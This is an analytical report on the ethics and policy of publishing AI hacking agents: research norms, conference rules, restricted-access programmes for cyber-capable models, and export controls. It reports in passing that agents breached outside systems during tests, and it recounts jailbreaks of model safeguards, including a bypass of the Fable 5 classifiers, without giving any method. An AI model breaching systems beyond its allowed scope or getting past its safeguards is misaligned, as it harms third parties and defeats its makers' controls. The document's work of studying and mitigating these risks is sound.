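Happe and Cito write that "safeguards commonly protect the experiment, not the public". About four times as many papers recognised the danger as took a concrete measure against it, such as limiting access to the agent for security reasons, reporting a vulnerability, or giving defenders advice specific to language models.

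The reviewers also tried a much more generous count. Twenty-three papers had no information on whether the code was available. If all of those teams had withheld it to prevent misuse, and general security advice also counted, 38 of the 54 papers would have contained some measure. The review covers only what researchers reported in their papers, so a team that warned a company without reporting it would appear to have done nothing. Its figures also can't be combined with those from 2025 to show a trend, because the two reviews chose and judged papers differently.

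Nine papers described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's maker. Happe and Cito trace this habit to two of the field's earliest well-known papers, one of which they wrote.

### From open tools to restricted ones

In 2025, Happe and Cito preferred open tools, as penetration testers traditionally have. In a July 2026 paper with Jasmin Wachter, they expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term. They still thought cheap testing might help defenders in the long run, but called for discussion of proportionate limits on access until defenders were better prepared or reliable technical controls existed.

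Happe and colleagues' main argument is about effort, and they illustrate it with cURL, a networking tool on billions of devices. A language model can write a plausible but false security report in seconds, and a person may need hours to reject it. The share of valid reports fell from the usual 15% to 5% in 2025, and in early 2026 cURL stopped paying for reports. But the reports then improved so much that cURL's founder was spending hours a day on good ones. They also cite Mozilla's 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 the year before. These cases are good evidence that AI both strains and helps defenders, but they don't measure attacks, so the forecast relies more on reasoning than on data. Happe and colleagues wrote just as ARTEX appeared, so they couldn't draw on its misuse, though they cite an attack on Thailand's finance ministry with a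 different open-source harness.

Happe and colleagues ask researchers to put defence first and to keep the offensive parts of their work behind access controls. They want toolmakers to build in logs so that investigators can trace what an agent did. They also ask toolmakers to name the exact models they used and test at least two, so that readers can judge how much of the ability comes from the framework. Finally, they call for a published safety review that lists the actions the framework refuses, those it can't reliably prevent because the model is unpredictable, and the ways someone could modify it. The details of possible modifications could also serve as a guide to removing the limits, so a team might do better to show them only to reviewers.

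Happe and colleagues also think it unfair to blame a framework's maker for misuse that nobody could have foreseen, such as when a user connects a newer, stronger model that defeats safeguards that worked at release. This excuse has become weaker because the general pattern is now easy to foresee. Cochise succeeded far more often with newer models, and anyone who publishes a framework today should expect theirs to do so too.

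Their advice to model makers is harder to follow. They favour open-weight models, which defenders can inspect and use freely, but want models with offensive capabilities kept closed and available only to customers whose identity the maker has checked. A capable general-purpose model is usually good at both defence and attack, so its maker would often have to choose between the two recommendations.

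Users remain responsible for the foreseeable actions of an agent they run, much as an employer is responsible for an employee. Happe and colleagues want a person to supervise any agent that runs outside a contained test network. They expect criminals to ignore this and direct their recommendations at everyone else.

Regulators could require human oversight in sectors that cybersecurity law already covers, such as finance, and fund help for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Happe and colleagues also want international rules, with clear exemptions for research. They point to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement between states, which added intrusion software to its list of controlled items in 2013. The wording threatened ordinary security work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders, and after protests the United States declined to apply it as written.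 The EU's AI Act exempts scientific research, but an open-source release might count as putting a system into service, which could bring a published agent back under the law.

### The proposed norms

An ethics statement should match the paper's results, so that readers can judge the risk of what the team built. This takes little work beyond honest writing. Happe and Cito's 2025 review found that Incalmo's ethics statement did not match its strong results. This mistake is easy to make with a toolkit like Incalmo, because a statement about what language models can do unaided would badly understate what people can do with the toolkit.

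Many researchers have also reassured readers that their agent is too weak for real crime. The next model can make that reassurance outdated, yet only two of the 54 papers warned that better models would make the agent more dangerous. Even an accurate statement does not stop attackers, and a team can write an excellent one about a tool it should not have released.

Isolated testing protects outsiders while the experiment runs, but it is less realistic because an artificial network is usually simpler than a real one. Most teams already test this way, but only 18 of the 54 papers described more than one independent protection, and a single protection can fail. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic compromised outside systems during tests. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes tests in which a team member watched every session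 and the team could stop the agent in three separate ways, by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. None of these measures limits what other people do with an agent they download after publication.

Defenders can use a paper's detection advice as soon as the paper is published. Only four of the 54 papers offered advice specific to language-model agents, such as traps that waste an agent's time. Thirteen others gave general advice, which security staff mostly know already. Better advice takes more work because the team has to run its agent against monitoring software that many test networks lack. The advice may be most useful in the first weeks after publication, before attackers adapt.

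Early notice gives people time to prepare, but it delays publication and carries some risk of a leak. Often nobody can fix the problem posed by an agent as a whole, but if the problem is a way around a model's safeguards, the model's maker can do something about it. Happe and Cito propose a common practice for reporting such bypasses, with enough time for the maker to respond before the method becomes widely known. The practice resembles the disclosure of software flaws, so most security researchers would know what to do. It would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

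Under staged release, researchers publish in steps and look for signs of harm before each one. A team might publish its measurements first, the method some months later, and the code last or not at all. This gives defenders time, and the team can still stop, but other researchers must wait for material they could build on. The main difficulty is that signs of harm appear late, as they did with ARTEX. The team also needs to decide in advance what would make it stop, because otherwise the schedule only delays full release.

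Releasing artefacts on request is a compromise between publishing the code and keeping it private. Other researchers can check the results, but casual attackers can't just download the tool. However, somebody has to assess each request fairly, and copies can leak. Suppose a team shares its code with 50 people, each with a 1% chance of passing it on or having it stolen. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With five recipients, it is about 5%. Because the risk grows with the number of copies, a team might prefer to let outsiders use the agent on the team's own computers.

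Outside review takes the decision about whether to publish away from people who gain prestige by publishing. Biology has a model in its oversight of dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate research that someone could misuse, for instance in biological warfare. Happe and colleagues suggest that before researchers publish a new attack capability, boards with a specific mandate should assess how it might spread. More dangerous capabilities would face stricter controls, as with the safety levels of biological laboratories. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself would stay in an isolated environment, and its developers would not release it openly.

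Such a board would need members who understand hacking. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) discusses earlier work that found that university ethics boards lack technical expertise. Critics also often complain that ethical assessment happens after the research is finished, when the dangerous tool already exists. Some researchers therefore want teams to register their plans in advance. But even a well-run university board would have no authority over an independent developer like Autumn-27.

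Withholding the working tool gives the most protection against low-skilled attackers, but it sacrifices realistic tests and full checks by outsiders. It may also lead a team to think it has done enough. Of the 27 papers that released neither code nor prompts, 7 included some measure against misuse, even counting general advice, compared with 11 of the 27 that released something. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is no evidence that secretive teams take more care in other ways. Only four papers reported withholding or restricting their code for security reasons.

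Teams can also withhold part of a result. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) tested ordinary coding agents on deliberately vulnerable practice systems. The team released its test harness, the outcome of every attempt and a few edited recordings, but withheld the full logs because they contained a large collection of working attacks. Readers could still check how the team had counted its successes. The decision was fairly easy because the agents were already available to everyone.

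### What conferences require

Academic conferences can enforce some of these norms, because researchers want their papers accepted. In 2026, four of the six security conferences that Happe and Cito examined referred authors directly or indirectly to the Menlo Report, a statement of research ethics that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. Hantke and colleagues recount that the report grew out of a dispute over whether researchers could infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

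The Menlo Report has four principles. Respect for persons is a reason to test only on systems whose owners have agreed, although the later victims of a published agent will not have agreed. Beneficence means doing good and limiting harm, and it covers most decisions about release. Justice concerns who carries the burden, which matters if large companies learn from a published agent while small firms suffer the attacks. Respect for law and the public interest supports reporting vulnerabilities and being open about possible misuse. The principles are fairly clear about how to run an experiment but much less helpful about publication, because they require researchers to weigh benefits against harms that nobody has measured.

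Conference rules on ethics have changed quickly. USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, made ethics sections mandatory in 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, the organisers rejected over 20% of the papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. For 2026, the conference also expected an analysis of everyone the research might affect. For 2027, it has dropped the requirement for an ethics section and only "strongly encouraged" authors to include one. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject it on ethical grounds.

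*IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* asked for an ethics section in every submission to IEEE S&P. For 2027, authors fill in an ethics field when they register and add the section to the paper only if it is accepted. IEEE S&P has the most specific rule on attack tools. It tells authors who present a new tool to discuss in detail whether and how people could use it for harm. The table compares these rules with those in ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* and those of NDSS, another security conference, and NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference.

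| Conference | Discussion of ethics | Code and other artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Authors must say how to get them or why they can't provide them |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Required at registration and in accepted papers | Strongly encouraged |
| NDSS 2027 | Separate section optional, but authors must address harm from publication | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |
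| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns | Required if the results depend on them, unless authors justify withholding |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Checklist required | Enough information to reproduce the results |

The rules on artefacts probably affect low-skilled attackers more than the rules on ethics statements do, and they mostly encourage openness. USENIX Security accepts a paper only if every submitted artefact that can be public is made publicly available. But both USENIX Security and ACM CCS let researchers withhold an artefact because of the danger of misuse, and both promise that reviewers will keep the material confidential. ACM CCS also suggests sharing partial or edited versions.

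NeurIPS asks researchers to release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI came with notices that set similar conditions, and attackers ignored them. The conference also prohibits circulating research that "facilitates illegal activity", which, read literally, would cover almost any working attack framework. Outsiders can't easily learn how reviewers apply this rule, because NeurIPS doesn't publicly label the papers that go to ethics review and lets researchers whose papers are accepted decide whether to publish the review they received.

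Several of the 20 researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed warned that too many rules would lead researchers to merely comply, with language models writing the ethics sections. Happe and Cito worry that researchers who build attack agents can satisfy most of the rules by describing the possible harm. A typical agent runs on a sealed network, involves no human participants and exploits only known vulnerabilities, so it needs neither an ethics review nor a report to a software vendor. They want conferences to ask directly what the team released, under what conditions, and how defenders can protect themselves.

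### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, a university team builds an agent that takes over a simulated company network in 12 of 20 attempts, at about $30 per attempt. The best public framework succeeds in 5 of 20 on the same network. The new agent exploits only known vulnerabilities and common configuration mistakes, so there is no vendor to notify, but the team had to bypass one commercial model's safeguards.

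Before deciding anything, the team reruns the agent with the same code and a newer model, and it succeeds in 17 of 20 attempts. The ethics statement should use this higher success rate, because anyone who downloaded the code could make the same change. The team also adds ordinary monitoring software to the network, which detects the agent in 16 of the 20 runs, usually within ten minutes. The paper can therefore recommend such monitoring to defenders and warn organisations that check their alerts only in the morning that they may respond too late.

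A beginner would do much better with this agent than with anything already public, so the team decides not to release it. The team sorts its material as follows.

| Material | Who receives it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates, costs, models tested and defences that worked | Everyone, in the paper | Helps defenders decide what to fix first |
| The general design, with the steps at which the agent failed | Everyone, in the paper | Lets experts understand the result, though it helps some attackers too |
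| Recordings of the agent's network traffic | Detection companies, before publication | They can prepare without having the agent |
| The working code and full logs | Vetted reviewers | They can check that the results are real |
| The safeguard bypass | The model's maker | Only the maker can repair it |
| An easy-to-install version | Nobody | It would help beginners most and add nothing to the science |

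Giving the code to conference reviewers is awkward because reviewers and authors must not learn each other's identities. USENIX Security and ACM CCS ask for anonymous links that don't track who opens them, and ACM CCS also forbids authors from hosting the material on systems they manage. These rules protect reviewers, but the team wouldn't know who had copied a working attack agent. It therefore submits a version without the parts that carry out attacks and explains the omission in the appendix on artefacts. It also invites researchers from another university to run the full agent on the team's own isolated machines and publish what they find. If the conference decides that it can't judge the paper without the complete code, the team may have to accept rejection.

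One member of the team objects that small organisations could use a publicly released agent to find their own weaknesses. This is a fair point, and the team could run tests for organisations that ask and can prove they own their networks. Testing on request would reach far fewer small organisations than a public download, but many of those with nobody to check their alerts would also have nobody to run the agent.

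The decision would be different if the agent had succeeded in only 5 of 20 attempts, as the public framework did. Beginners would then gain little from the code, and the benefit to researchers checking the work could justify releasing it. The team agrees to repeat the comparison in six months. It also agrees that better public tools alone won't justify publishing, because every team could use that argument. The code would also have to offer defenders something that the paper and the traffic recordings don't.

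## Restricted access by AI laboratories and governments

An AI company's best model for breaking into networks may also be its best model for programming. Withholding it from everyone would cost the company sales, while releasing it without limits would help attackers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all turned to restricted access, giving a capability only to vetted users.

These users never receive a copy of the model, so the company can still block their requests or close their accounts. ARTEX's developer had no such control over people who downloaded it. A company can also start with a few users and admit more as its safeguards improve or its competitors catch up.

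### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also written many exploits without human guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that such abilities would soon spread to less careful developers, so defenders needed a head start.

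Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote.

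It makes sense to start with large software makers. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a dentist's office gets the repair through an automatic update and doesn't need access to the model. But the update won't fix a server that the dentist's IT supplier misconfigured, and attack agents often exploit that kind of weakness.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the project was adding about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. It also reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access.

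### Claude Fable 5 and its safeguards

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a classifier detects a request related to offensive hacking, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, because some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together.

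In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to evade them. Testers in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults, did try, and over 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak (a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour). Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it's probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

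Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

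The government lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability, but this is the company's own account of a dispute about its product. Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming.

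According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the US government restricted Anthropic's models and also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Epoch AI's review of the danger

Many people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it as separate skills.

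Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics found the two models roughly equal because they relied on results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, one of the harder tests.

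The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious vulnerabilities as their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was subsidising the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in cURL and raised four false alarms, though cURL's maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. The startup AISLE showed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, but recognising a known flaw may be much easier than finding it first.

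Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were not just hype, and that general access would have forced defenders to fix flaws much faster. The clearer of its two findings matters more for low-skilled attackers, because thousands of known flaws remain unfixed and beginners mostly lack a working exploit.

### Current schemes for vetted users

OpenAI started with a wider group than Anthropic did. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a programme that gave more capable models to users who passed stricter checks. The highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests. In August OpenAI added two tiers of access to Daybreak, its programme for security defenders. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for hacking.

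OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a very large difference between the tiers in how often models answered a set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% under Daybreak Red. Blue is evidently meant for people who investigate break-ins and repair software, and is almost useless for the most offensive work.

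In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level on its own risk scale, in its next general-purpose model, Astra. It delayed the release, and in September said that it would soon release Astra to everyone but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

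Google began in July with a small pilot for governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). By September the pilot had become the Fairwind Program, with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and the makers of widely used technology.

The table compares the current terms set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's Daybreak help page and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

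| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | May apply for the lowest of three tiers | May apply for Blue but not Red | No route for individuals; organisations apply through Google Cloud |
| Checks | Identity or business documents, plus proof of professional testing for the higher tiers | Identity, intended use and the applicant's ability to improve security | Background checks on the organisation's security and ethical record |
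| What users receive | Fewer blocks on Claude models, including Mythos | Fewer refusals on some general models; hacking models in Red | A security version of Gemini and an agent that repairs code |
| Monitoring | Anthropic keeps data to investigate misuse, with some exemptions | OpenAI monitors use; approval brings no exemption from data retention | Partners must track their employees' use |
| Work for clients | Needs separate approval | Not allowed, but a separate partner programme exists | Partners may not share or resell access |

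Anthropic and OpenAI treat individuals quite differently. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can apply to use Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive work, and the company aims to answer within two days. At OpenAI, the same person can get fewer refusals on some older models, but the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Red.

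Offensive work is harder to get approved. Anthropic's middle tier, for penetration testers, requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls, and allows at most 75 users. The top tier allows at most 25 users and covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government, and Glasswing's existing members are moving into this tier. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in all tiers.

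These checks probably work best against beginners. A teenager who wants to rob a bank's customers has no registered company, certificates or client to vouch for them. A spy may have all three. One member of the Chinese-speaking espionage team that Anthropic described in September had been an intern at a security company.

A beginner could still steal an approved account. The hacktivist in the same report used other people's access for a month, so account security rules matter about as much as vetting. Anthropic makes users of its lowest tier replace their access keys at least every seven days and will require phishing-resistant login from 15 December 2026. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to use a physical security key.

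### How access widens

Anthropic has widened access partly by giving people the model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. Security companies can therefore build Mythos into products that return only a suggested patch or an alert, so customers can repair their own code but can't ask for an exploit. Some risk remains, because someone who reads a description of a flaw in shared software can use it to attack everyone else who runs that software.

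The price has fallen as well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Glasswing's members were due to pay for Mythos Preview after their free use ran out. Within eight months, an ordinary researcher could apply for a stronger and much cheaper successor to a model that had been restricted to about 50 organisations because of its danger. A head start should work this way, provided that the first group used the time well. Few of the reported flaws in Anthropic's public ledger have a recorded fix, which suggests that repairs took much longer than discovery.

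### Objections to restricted access

Small defenders and independent researchers are the last to get access under these schemes, although small organisations are among the most likely victims of low-skilled attackers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI companies now help decide which security firms get the best tools, and therefore which can compete. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argued against both unrestricted release and its rivals' approach of confining the capability to "a small number of selected organizations".

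Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security and its tier for individuals partly address this objection. A small penetration-testing firm can qualify for the middle tier without formal accreditation if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. A talented amateur with none of these can't qualify for that tier, and many good security researchers began as amateurs. A small business with no security staff would have little use for the model itself and has more to gain from products that run Mythos in the background.

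Safeguards also hinder legitimate security testing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI admits that its safeguards can block legitimate work, and Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless to catch more harmful ones. Even approved users should expect some refusals. This can leave defenders more restricted than criminals, who can avoid these refusals by using open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff had to switch to an open-weight model themselves to investigate a break-in.

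A wide margin for error is easier to defend when a refused user can get access another way, such as through a vetting scheme that answers in two days. It is harder to defend for penetration testers, since Anthropic aims to process their applications in two weeks and currently takes longer because of high demand. A tester whose contract starts on Monday will probably use another model.

Some critics also suspect that AI companies use warnings of danger as marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch with OpenAI's cautious announcement of GPT-2 in 2019. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". Both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly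 in record amounts, and a model described as too powerful to release could impress investors.

Outside tests are the best way to assess Anthropic's disputed claims. Tests by AISI and Epoch AI support its claims about exploits more than its claims about finding flaws. A company also gives up revenue when it withholds a product.

The most serious objection to restricting access as a defense against low-skilled attackers is that open-weight models catch up. AISI found them about seven months behind the leading closed models on its 32-step attack. With the same lag, they would reach the level of Mythos Preview around November 2026. Attackers using ARTEX have already done a lot of damage with cheaper models that none of these schemes cover.

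Restricted access therefore gives defenders time more than lasting safety. Seven months is long enough for a browser maker to fix hundreds of flaws and send everyone an update, but far too short to replace a hospital's old equipment or persuade thousands of small companies to change how they manage passwords.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Restricted access can cover a model's discoveries as well as the model itself. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two findings by researchers who used Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improved attacks on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. Neither finding affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate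 risk.

Researchers who found a weakness in a system that people use would face a harder choice. The case for secrecy would be stronger than for most software flaws, because replacing a cryptographic standard takes years and involves almost every device that uses it. The master-key problem was similar because one discovery affected every building with the same kind of lock. But secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the same weakness, and it can delay work on a replacement. Whoever keeps the secret must also be trustworthy. America's National Security Agency protects government systems and also breaks foreign codes, so it could use an unpublished weakness for spying as well as defence.

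For now, few beginners could exploit a mathematical weakness in cryptography, but more could if somebody turned it into a working tool. Careful disclosure would have to keep such a tool out of circulation while telling the designers of cryptographic systems enough to replace what is broken.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments tried to restrict hacking tools long before AI attack agents existed. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a list of sensitive goods and apply it through their own export laws. Their 2013 controls targeted companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

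The members controlled the products used to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. They defined intrusion software roughly as software that evades monitoring or defeats protections to take data or run outside commands. They intended to catch the sellers of spying systems without making criminals of people whose computers had been infected.

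Security researchers objected most to the control on knowledge. A report to a foreign software company often explains how to exploit a flaw in the company's product, so researchers might have needed a licence to send it. Colleagues in two countries might also have needed one to analyse an attack together. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

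In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement narrowed its export controls on intrusion software. They exempted information that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, and limited the control on tools for operating intrusion software to those designed for its command and control. The United States adopted its own version in 2021, with further exceptions for ordinary security work.

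The EU applies the Wassenaar list through Regulation 2021/821, under which sending software electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export. The regulation also lets authorities require a licence for unlisted surveillance products if a buyer may use them for repression or serious human rights violations. That provision concerns covert monitoring of people, so it fits spyware much better than a framework for breaking into networks.

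None of this does much to restrict a freely published attack framework. The regulation's software controls exempt software in the public domain, defined as software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". American law has a similar exemption for most published software. A developer may therefore need a licence to sell an attack framework to one customer abroad, but not to publish it for free. This can discourage caution, because sending unpublished code to a vetted reviewer in another country may count as an export, while posting it on GitHub does not.

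Without the exemption, governments could require licenses for scientific publication, and honest researchers would be much easier to stop than criminals. ARTEX also came from a developer in China, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The order against Fable 5 shows that export law can quickly cut off access to software when one company runs it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could obey within hours because every user depended on computers the company could switch off. With ARTEX, a government could at most have pressed GitHub and similar sites to remove their copies.

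Criminal law comes closer. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to punish people who distribute hacking tools intending them to be used for crime, and it excludes authorised testing. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also covers anyone who supplies a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" in an offence. A developer who publishes a framework for testers is unlikely to meet either standard. Someone who keeps distributing it after reading about the robberies might be at more risk under the British rule, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that belief.
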